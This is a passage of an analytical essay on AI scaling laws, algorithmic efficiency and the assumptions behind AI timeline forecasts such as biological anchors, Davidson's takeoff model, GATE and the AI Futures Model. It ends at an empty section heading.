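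This is the best public evidence that algorithms have recently mattered more than compute, but it sets only an upper limit. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for each model, so outsiders can't plot loss against compute. "Most" also allows exceptions, and the statement doesn't cover unreleased models. Even if Anthropic had published exact figures for every model, a fall in loss at constant compute would show that the curve had moved down but wouldn't show whether its slope had changed. Outsiders could measure the slope only if Anthropic also published smaller models trained with the same methods.

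### How much is AI speeding up the research?

AI systems might be producing some of the better algorithms themselves. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. The timing supports OpenAI's account, because models released early in 2026 came largely from research done in 2025, when AI systems were much weaker.

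Tests on the NanoGPT speedrun also suggest that AI models contributed little until the middle of 2026. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a training program that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. People had needed roughly $2,500 for each percentage point. The easy improvements were already gone, and later models may do much better.

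Anthropic also gives people the credit for the advances behind Mythos Preview, a model whose test scores jumped in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the researchers involved and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic admits that it can't publish the supporting details.

By contrast, METR estimated that after October 2025 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR measured ability, not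 loss, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

If AI is doing more of the research, loss could fall faster each year while each algorithm still followed an ordinary power law. Faster research moves a developer to the next algorithm's curve sooner. This produces a kink in loss against date, but not in loss against compute unless the new algorithms have a different slope.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

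OpenAI argues that loss tracks ability well over long periods. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 have brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Over shorter periods the connection can fail completely. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

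| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140. This is Kaplan's main objection to OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss.

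A lower loss can still help, despite GPT-4.5's low score. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss, and neither model had the extensive reasoning training of o1 and o3. Better pretraining and better reasoning training both raise ability, but OpenAI gained more from reasoning training in 2024 and 2025.

The gains continued through the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. (Epoch's scale differs slightly from Anthropic's, on which o3 scores 149.) On OpenAI's graph, however, the base model of GPT-5.2 is still close to GPT-4. The loss barely changed during a period when the models became much better.

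### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as the writer would have. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, such as a math question with a known answer, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at working through a problem in steps, checking its results and starting again when something goes wrong.

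Small changes in such behaviour can have large effects. If a solution takes 100 steps and each is right 99 percent of the time, the whole solution is right about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes gains even more. These gains don't affect the published loss, which describes the base model before reinforcement learning.

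Reinforcement learning has scaling curves too, but they have a different shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours on graphics chips to study how performance grows with compute in this stage. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts at held-out mathematics problems that succeed, and fitted

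R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid) when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Far above C_mid, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as a power law, C^(−B), much like the curves for loss.

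Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the rest, up to 100,000 chip-hours. Some changes to the training method mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. The best method at low compute can therefore fall behind as compute grows, as happens when two scaling laws cross. A larger base model also reached a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with about a sixth of the compute. Better pretraining therefore still helps after reinforcement learning, even where the effect of reinforcement learning is much easier to see.

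In OpenAI's launch charts for o1 and o3, the score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from about 26 to 88 percent as compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. If the curve starts near zero and levels off at 100 percent, these figures give a rough estimate of 0.33 for B, which means that ten times the compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Such a large increase in compute was possible because developers had used so little on this stage before. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

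Total training compute then no longer predicts ability on its own. Two developers can use the same amount of compute, divide it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and get models with different losses and abilities. A curve of the best possible ability for each amount of compute still exists, but finding it requires searching over both splits and algorithms.

### One trend or two?

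Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this change in test results by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the following months. The measures were Epoch AI's capabilities index, a combined mathematics index, the coding benchmark WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ability had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML.

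For those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This is a jump plus a kink in the terms used for algorithm families, although the horizontal axis is time, not compute. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not clearly favour a sudden change over a gradual one.

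The break also can't be assigned to one cause, because longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute to answer each question all arrived within a few months of one another. The measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

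The choice of curve can easily decide the result. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, which would mean that progress was slowing. METR's later evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. A sigmoid may well describe progress from one method, such as the first few years of reinforcement learning, but it will predict a slowdown even if another method is about to take over.

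It is also unclear whether Anthropic's capability scores show a jump or a change of slope. Its models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above that trend. Mythos Preview, from a new and larger family of models, was far above it. The public models alone could be described as showing a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph with Anthropic's unreleased models included and found that a jump alone no longer fits, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. That increase in slope is smaller than the doubling METR estimated, because the jump accounts for part of the rise.

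Capability scores also lack a natural unit. In Epoch's mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A gain of 10 points means higher odds of success on these tests, and different tests could stretch or compress parts of the scale. A bend in capability scores is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the underlying technology than a bend in loss measured on fixed data.

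### Good predictions, poor recall

Two base models with the same loss can have different abilities even before reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues' linear models suggested by doing poorly at retrieval.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba model predicts ordinary text much better. The transformer can look up the name directly, while Mamba has to fit the whole list into a fixed-size memory before it receives the question.

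A weakness in exact recall barely raises a model's average loss, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on it. If 1 percent of tokens do, and the model's loss on those tokens is 1 nat higher, its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues found larger differences between otherwise identical training runs.

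## Which forecasts depend on a single smooth curve?

Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI assume that better algorithms shift one curve without changing its slope. Forecasts of when leading developers will reach a given level of ability can still be accurate if this assumption is wrong, as long as they use roughly the right average rate of algorithmic progress. Forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve, or of what happens if compute and research grow at different speeds, depend much more on the assumption.

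### Turning better algorithms into extra compute

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in one number, effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines it as the physical compute that a given level of performance would require if algorithms had not improved. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a reference algorithm and plot its performance against compute.
2. Train a model with a newer algorithm, using C FLOP, and measure its performance.
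3. Find the point on the reference curve with the same performance. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.
4. Divide the effective compute by C. The result is the efficiency multiplier, S.

A forecaster runs the steps backwards. They project C from spending and chip prices, project S from past algorithmic progress, multiply the two and read the performance off the reference curve. If S is 10, a training run of 10^25 FLOP should perform as well as the reference algorithm would with 10^26. In symbols, with g for the reference curve and t for the date,

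L(C, t) = g(S(t) · C)

Here S depends on the date but not on C, so the algorithms of a given year must save the same proportion of compute at every budget. For power laws with a shared floor, this means equal exponents. The formula can represent a jump, as a sudden rise in S, but not a change of slope. Epoch AI acknowledges in its explanation that the concept assumes parallel lines.

### Forecasts that start from 2020 algorithms

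Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a forecast of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The largest estimate, 10^45 FLOP, was a guess at all the computation that animal brains had done in evolutionary history. She then projected how quickly bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training affordable. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes her projection of algorithmic progress as a steady exponential, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale of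 training.

Cotra based the pace of that exponential mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that nobody has trained. She also considered the chance of a breakthrough that would make an otherwise impossible training run feasible. Scott Alexander quotes her explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), including her admission that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

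That component turned out to be the weakest. Alexander compares an assumed improvement of about 1.3-fold a year with an actual one of about 3-fold, which over ten years is the difference between a 14-fold gain and a 59,000-fold gain. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than halving every 16 months, which would have meant 1.7-fold a year. That choice explains nearly a third of the difference on a log scale. Alexander attributes the error largely to using AlexNet's performance as the target, because matching it had become an easy task and measured progress is much faster on hard ones.

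If all curves were parallel, the choice of target would make no difference. The single-curve assumption may therefore explain part of the largest error in the biological anchors forecast, although image recognition and language could also have progressed at different rates.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He kept 2020 algorithms as the reference and treated every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the framework as ranking all current and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale.

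Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. His full simulation also lets AI speed up research and the economy along the way, which shortens the time to five years with his best-guess inputs. The median across many simulations was about three years.

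Davidson explicitly assumes that developers will build AGI, an AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, by improving current methods rather than discovering a new paradigm. He treats this as a limitation to correct by judgment. He lowered the tenth percentile for the length of the transition from 0.8 years to 0.3, partly to allow for sudden progress that his framework can't represent.

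### What if nobody knows the method yet?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the biological anchors approach was fundamentally flawed because the compute an AI needs depends on how it is built, and he expected a change of method too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress. Alexander illustrates the point with aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. A new method might reach results that the reference algorithm could not match with any amount of compute. Step 3 would then have no matching point, and the effective compute multiplier would be undefined.

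Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's date was too late. If deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

One reply is that Cotra's framework allowed for some of this, since it could assign probability to the case where no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but values the method as a way to set bounds. This answers part of the objection, because an unknown method that needs less compute can only bring the date forward, but it would not justify a precise date.

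Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten is the most empirical. He writes that by 2026 no new paradigm had appeared and effective compute was still a workable measure of progress. He sees only two kinks in the history of AI. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to use more compute while answering. He also says Yudkowsky was right that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's, but for a different reason, because deep learning itself succeeded sooner than she expected.

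The record since 2020 is good evidence that the framework can survive several years of rapid progress. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's objection, because transformers dominated language modelling throughout that time, and a smooth curve for one model family doesn't show what will happen when another replaces it. Also, neither of Alexander's kinks is in the curve of loss against compute. The last major change of family in language modelling is a better test. It came in 2017, three years before Cotra's report.

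### Letting research drive the multiplier

Later models make algorithmic progress depend on research instead of only on the date. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, simulate how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. They measure software efficiency S in effective FLOP per FLOP and assume that it grows at the rate

(dS/dt)/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

I is spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, and λ sets how much it helps to spend more. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Users of the model can change all these settings and cap S.

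Training compute does not appear in the equation, so the multiplier cannot depend on it. The paper acknowledges this, giving the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten for one with 10^15. It cites Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments as a real case. It also notes that a single index does not distinguish between reducing the compute needed for existing abilities and making new ones possible. For example, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs may match existing abilities with little compute without helping developers go beyond them. Milestones in automation could therefore arrive earlier or later than the paper's model predicts.

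Erdil and colleagues defend effective compute as a useful approximation. They argue that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software, and that researchers know too little about efficiency and new abilities to model them separately. They also note that leading companies use the concept in planning, as Anthropic did in its safety policy. Its popularity shows that it is practical, but it could be practical even if the slopes differed, as long as companies compared models of similar size.

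The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its original timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons and assumed that faster research would permanently speed up software progress by the same amount. This ignored the possibility that improvements get harder to find. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected that mistake and added the compute used for experiments. With median settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, mostly because the new model gave less weight to early automation of research.

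The group has since moved its forecasts earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The newer model still multiplies training compute by software efficiency. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project explains that it treats Epoch's capabilities index as a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute:

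index = a + b · log₁₀ C + b · log₁₀ S

Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points whatever the level of software, so the lines for different years are parallel. The forecasters call the idea of one number for training compute "increasingly fraught". They now display the index by default, partly because effective compute is undefined without a chosen measure of performance.

They are also somewhat reassured that three methods of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need produce similar dates. The methods extrapolate time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Their agreement is useful evidence about that threshold, but it does little to support parallel curves, because all three methods feed into the same model of how effective compute grows.

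### One series of models, two rates of progress

Once slopes differ, the multiplier depends on compute. With the LSTM as the reference algorithm, the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give the modern transformer a multiplier of

S(C) ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.39

where C is the transformer's budget. Ten times the physical compute raises S by a factor of about 2.4, so effective compute grows 24-fold.

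Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute. They assume that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. The efficiency of the series relative to LSTMs then improves by about 63 percent a year, which would be about 130-fold over a decade. They also assume that the series is always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero.

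Both rates describe the same models, and either one gives the right loss if the forecaster uses it with the matching curve. Combining a rate from one reference algorithm with the curve of another gives the wrong loss. If a forecaster applies the 63 percent rate to the transformer curve, the transformer's steeper slope counts twice, once in the curve and once in the multiplier. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the forecast for reducible loss after ten years is 27 percent of its starting value using the curve alone, but 17 percent with the double count.

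Cotra expressed the compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms but took her rate of progress mainly from comparisons with AlexNet, a network from 2012. The AI Futures Model partly avoids this mismatch because it is calibrated to the current rate of progress, with present-day training methods as the reference.

The compute budget used to measure progress makes a similar difference. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares two estimates for 2017 to 2025. With budgets that grew over the period, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, so the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold and the halving time was about 13 months. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the transformer, so the halving time would be much longer without it.

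### A back-test on the transformer

Suppose a forecaster in 2017 knows only LSTMs and has the LSTM curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, along with their irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The forecaster wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget that the same paper assigns to 2023. The table compares three possible forecasts with the value from the transformer curve. The second and third add six years of steady algorithmic progress, the second at Hernandez and Brown's rate for images and the third at roughly Ho and colleagues' rate for language.

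| Method | Multiplier | Loss at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM curve, no algorithmic progress | 1 | 3.21 |
| LSTM curve, compute requirement halves every 16 months | 23 | 2.96 |
| LSTM curve, compute requirement halves every 8 months | 512 | 2.76 |
| Transformer curve | – | 2.66 |

Without any algorithmic progress, the forecast is too high by 0.55 nats. The forecaster expects a model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, but the transformer curve implies 14.

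The transformer's two gains over the LSTM at this budget are about 360 and about 3,600. The larger is the relevant one for effective compute, because effective compute measures how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer. The forecaster would have had to assume a halving time of about six months to get exactly the right answer from the LSTM curve.

Assuming a steady rate of 8 months removes more than four-fifths of the error, even though the forecaster's curve has the wrong slope and the forecast includes nothing about transformers. But the forecast benefits from hindsight, because forecasters in 2017 didn't have this rate. Ho and colleagues estimated it from results up to 2023, including many from transformers.

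An average rate can make up for a wrong slope near one budget, but not over the whole range. For a model trained with 10^17 FLOP, the LSTM curve with a multiplier of 512 predicts a loss of 3.80, while the transformer curve gives 4.16, so the forecast is much too optimistic. At 10^24 FLOP, the forecast is too pessimistic by 0.14 nats.

This comparison is between two extrapolations, not between a forecast and a measured result, and both curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the runs. If better tuning had made the LSTM's curve parallel to the transformer's, with the same loss at 10^16 FLOP, the first forecast would have been 2.81 instead of 3.21. Most of the error therefore depends on a difference in slope that small experiments have not settled.

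### Where an average rate is enough

Cotra's forecast depends much more on the average rate of progress than on its smoothness, because the target is distant and budgets and algorithms improve together along the way. In the data Alexander uses, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from physical compute and 3.0-fold from algorithms. At that pace, an unexpected 50-fold gain, the top of the range estimated for the transformer in 2017, would bring the target about 20 months closer.

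An error in the yearly growth rate has a much larger effect. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raises the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's inputs moves the model's median date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson's estimate of how long the transition will take is more sensitive to jumps. The same 50-fold gain would cover 1.7 of the four orders of magnitude between partial and full automation, which in his simple calculation would shorten the transition from eight years to less than five. A 3,600-fold gain would shorten it to less than one year. A discovery made before the transition starts would bring it forward but not necessarily shorten it. An average rate over decades doesn't show whether a jump would come before or during the transition.

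*GATE* and the AI Futures Model rely most on the assumption of parallel curves when compute and research stop growing together. If some of the measured progress in algorithms came from running the same algorithms at larger scale, slower growth in compute would slow that progress even if research continued as before. *GATE* does not link the multiplier to training compute in this way. The AI Futures Model includes experiment compute, which helps researchers find improvements, but this differs from an existing improvement becoming more valuable in a larger training run.

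A multiplier estimated at the largest budgets may also be wrong for developers with less compute. Josephson gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. He says the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. A developer training a much smaller model could not count on the same proportional saving.

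The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the next few years depend less on past changes in slope, because the forecasters calibrate to recent progress. A new change could still make their dates wrong. Kokotajlo has considered whether to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the time-horizon trend. The dates already depend heavily on the curve chosen for that trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one setting, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

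The project's simplest forecast doesn't use the compute curve. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Raising that difference from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation doesn't require equal slopes or even a measure of effective compute, but it assumes that whatever has been making AI more useful to programmers will continue at the same pace.

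## What would change in forecasts and policy if the curve breaks?

Forecasts would shift to later dates if algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, or if current methods stall. They would shift to earlier dates if someone finds a family of algorithms whose performance rises faster with compute, or a method that needs far less compute. These breaks also matter for policy because several laws identify the most powerful models by their training compute.

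### Gains that grow with compute

In notes from August 2026, Forethought contrasts two pictures of algorithmic research. In one, researchers draw from a fixed pool of improvements, each of which saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. In the other, each new level of compute opens another pool, which researchers gradually exhaust, and its improvements become more valuable as training runs grow.

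The case for the second picture rests on the transformer and on Hoffmann's correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Forethought thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have understated this case by using a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Greater Leverage* puts that gain at 7 for 10^22 FLOP, while *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* finds 20 at only 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both papers the gain rises with compute.

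A rough calculation shows how this would change a forecast. Suppose algorithms improve 2.83-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and growing compute alone contributes a factor of 1.63, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. New inventions then contribute the remaining factor of 1.74. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would take.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithmic progress independent of compute | Part of it dependent on compute |
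|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.0-fold | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| None | 6.6 years | 12.5 years |

If compute keeps growing as before, the two assumptions give the same date. If growth slows by half on a log scale, the dates differ by only about seven months, but if growth stops, the wait nearly doubles. The last column could be too pessimistic because the 1.63-fold figure depends on the disputed LSTM slope, or too optimistic because researchers with less compute would run fewer experiments and probably invent less.

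Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet. If he is right, progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Progress could therefore still slow if a company's total compute stopped growing.

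Forethought has its own doubts, mainly about whether results for pretraining loss carry over to useful ability. Much of the recent gain in ability came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training probably works better at scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at lower performance. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. A clean experiment would be difficult because the main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed test. Some improvements may shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training data helps at low compute but that not filtering is best with enough compute.

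Scale-dependent gains also favour large developers, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. On their curves, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute has 17 percent more reducible loss if both train LSTMs and 24 percent more if both train transformers. A small developer can still compete by inventing better methods. Magic, which says it doesn't yet have 100,000 chips, reports that it matched a leading open model with a run costing about $0.5 million. Its advantage would last only until a larger company adopted the same methods.

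### Automated research with fixed compute

The hardest case to forecast is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI very quickly through better algorithms while total compute stays constant. If much of past progress needed growing compute, automated researchers would have fewer improvements to find than the historical record suggests. Forethought accepts this argument but also gives one in the opposite direction.

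If each level of compute has its own pool of improvements, past pools are a poor guide to future ones. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might have access to many algorithms that would be useless at 10^27. Forethought suspects that larger scales offer more room for improvement, based on two analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things other primates can't. Organising 10,000 people well also probably gains more than organising ten well. These analogies make the idea plausible but don't show how large the new pools would be. Scale dependence is therefore a better reason to widen a forecast of automated research than to shift it in either direction.

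According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns in its study of Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It was also free to expand its computing capacity during the period studied, so the study didn't test what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

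### A steeper family that looks worse at first

A new algorithm family could have a steeper slope than the transformer and still perform worse in every small test. Researchers would probably abandon it, and if someone tried it again years later with a much larger budget, it would look like a sudden breakthrough. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 if discovered today, but by a factor of 100 if discovered later, when training runs were larger.

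In a hypothetical example, the current and new families have the same irreducible loss, but the current family has a scaling exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.12. At 10^19 FLOP, the new family has 10 percent more reducible loss than the current one.

| Old family's training compute (FLOP) | New family's reducible loss at the same compute, relative to the old | Compute the new family needs to match the old |
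|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.10 | 2.2 times as much |
| 10^21 | 1.00 | About the same |
| 10^23 | 0.91 | 0.48 times as much |
| 10^25 | 0.83 | 0.22 times as much |

A developer who tests at 10^19 FLOP and compares only the two losses would reject the new family. One who also measures the slopes could spot its promise before it is any better. The procedure is to train both families at several budgets, tune each one separately at every budget, subtract the irreducible loss, and fit a line to each on logarithmic axes. If random variation changes each reducible loss by a proportion σ, the typical error in a fitted slope is

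σ / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

where x_i is the natural logarithm of each budget and x̄ is their average. The error in the difference between two slopes is √2 times larger.

Kaplan and colleagues reported differences of 0.02 to 0.05 nats between identical runs, which would make σ about 3 percent at a reducible loss of 1 nat. With two budgets a factor of ten apart, the typical error in the difference in slope is 0.026, which would hide the true difference of 0.02. With three budgets over a hundredfold range the error is 0.013, and with four over a thousandfold range it is 0.008, which would probably be small enough. If the budgets ran from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, the developer would notice the steeper slope at about the point where the new family caught up.

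Such a test is cheap for a large company. Magic's largest reported run used about 10^24 FLOP and cost about $4 million, which suggests roughly $4,000 for a run of 10^21. Training each family 20 times at each of the four budgets to find good settings would cost a little under $200,000. Extending the range to 10^23 FLOP would raise the cost to about $18 million. These figures leave out salaries and the lower efficiency of small runs, but a leading developer could still screen many designs at the smaller scale and test only the most promising ones at the larger one.

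More runs don't remove tuning errors. If an unfamiliar family's settings get worse as its models grow, as with the LSTM, its slope will look shallower than it is. A developer could therefore miss a steeper family even with an otherwise careful experiment. The most useful check is to predict the loss of a larger run before training it.

OpenAI thinks important discoveries of this general kind may be close. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, says researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this on how suddenly OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. He acknowledges that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so it may not speed up as much. He doesn't say whether the advances would change the curve's slope or only its level.

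The surprise may be smaller because a steep method becomes easier to notice as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly implemented transformer might then be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so researchers could hardly overlook it. This argument is convincing for very large differences, but the new family's advantage in the table is less than a factor of 5 at 10^25 FLOP, which a poor implementation could easily hide.

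If a new family of algorithms has a steeper curve, performance jumps when developers adopt it and improves faster afterwards. With these exponents, increasing compute 4.1-fold a year would lower the new family's reducible loss as quickly as a 5.4-fold yearly increase would lower the old family's. The forecast date moves earlier, and the range of plausible dates widens because the size of the jump depends on when someone finds the method.

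### A method that needs far less compute

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a more radical change. He argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models probably won't produce superhuman intelligence, and that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one the brain uses, could do so with very little training compute.

The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible. People have mastered mathematics, engineering and science, for which evolution did not specifically prepare them, after hearing and reading far fewer words than a language model trains on. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, thirty years of experience amounts to about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's law on frontier AI. Training a model that efficiently may be possible, but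 nobody now knows how to do it.

Byrnes also thinks such a method would give little warning. Language models learn by imitating what people write, which makes even a weak one useful. A system that had to figure out for itself how the world works might seem commercially irrelevant until it understood a great deal, and by then it might need only a little more research to surpass people. Forecasters would not have a long series of mediocre products from which to draw a trend.

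Paul Christiano has long argued that progress will be more gradual, with people building and using a weaker version of a technology before a much stronger one. The history of machine learning mostly supports him. The highest estimates put the transformer's gain in translation at a factor of 20 to 50, vision transformers eventually performed about as well as improved convolutional networks, and the neural version of Stockfish gained about as much as a year of ordinary progress. None of these changes came close to letting a tiny training run replace a vast one. But they were all made within neural networks or an existing chess program, so they are weaker evidence about a method built on different principles.

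Today's AI industry could make the early period shorter than in the past. If a brain-like system showed clear promise, companies could scale it up quickly because they already have the chips, engineers and research agents. Progress might then be gradual from one experiment to the next but still seem very fast to a government or a forecaster.

Forecasters can't use trends in compute to date such a discovery, but they can add a yearly chance that someone makes it. A chance of 2 percent a year gives 18 percent over a decade, and 5 percent gives 40 percent. Either choice moves part of the forecast earlier without changing the estimate for the case where current methods continue. Both yearly figures are guesses, and a smooth record for transformers is little help in choosing between them.

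### Today's methods stall

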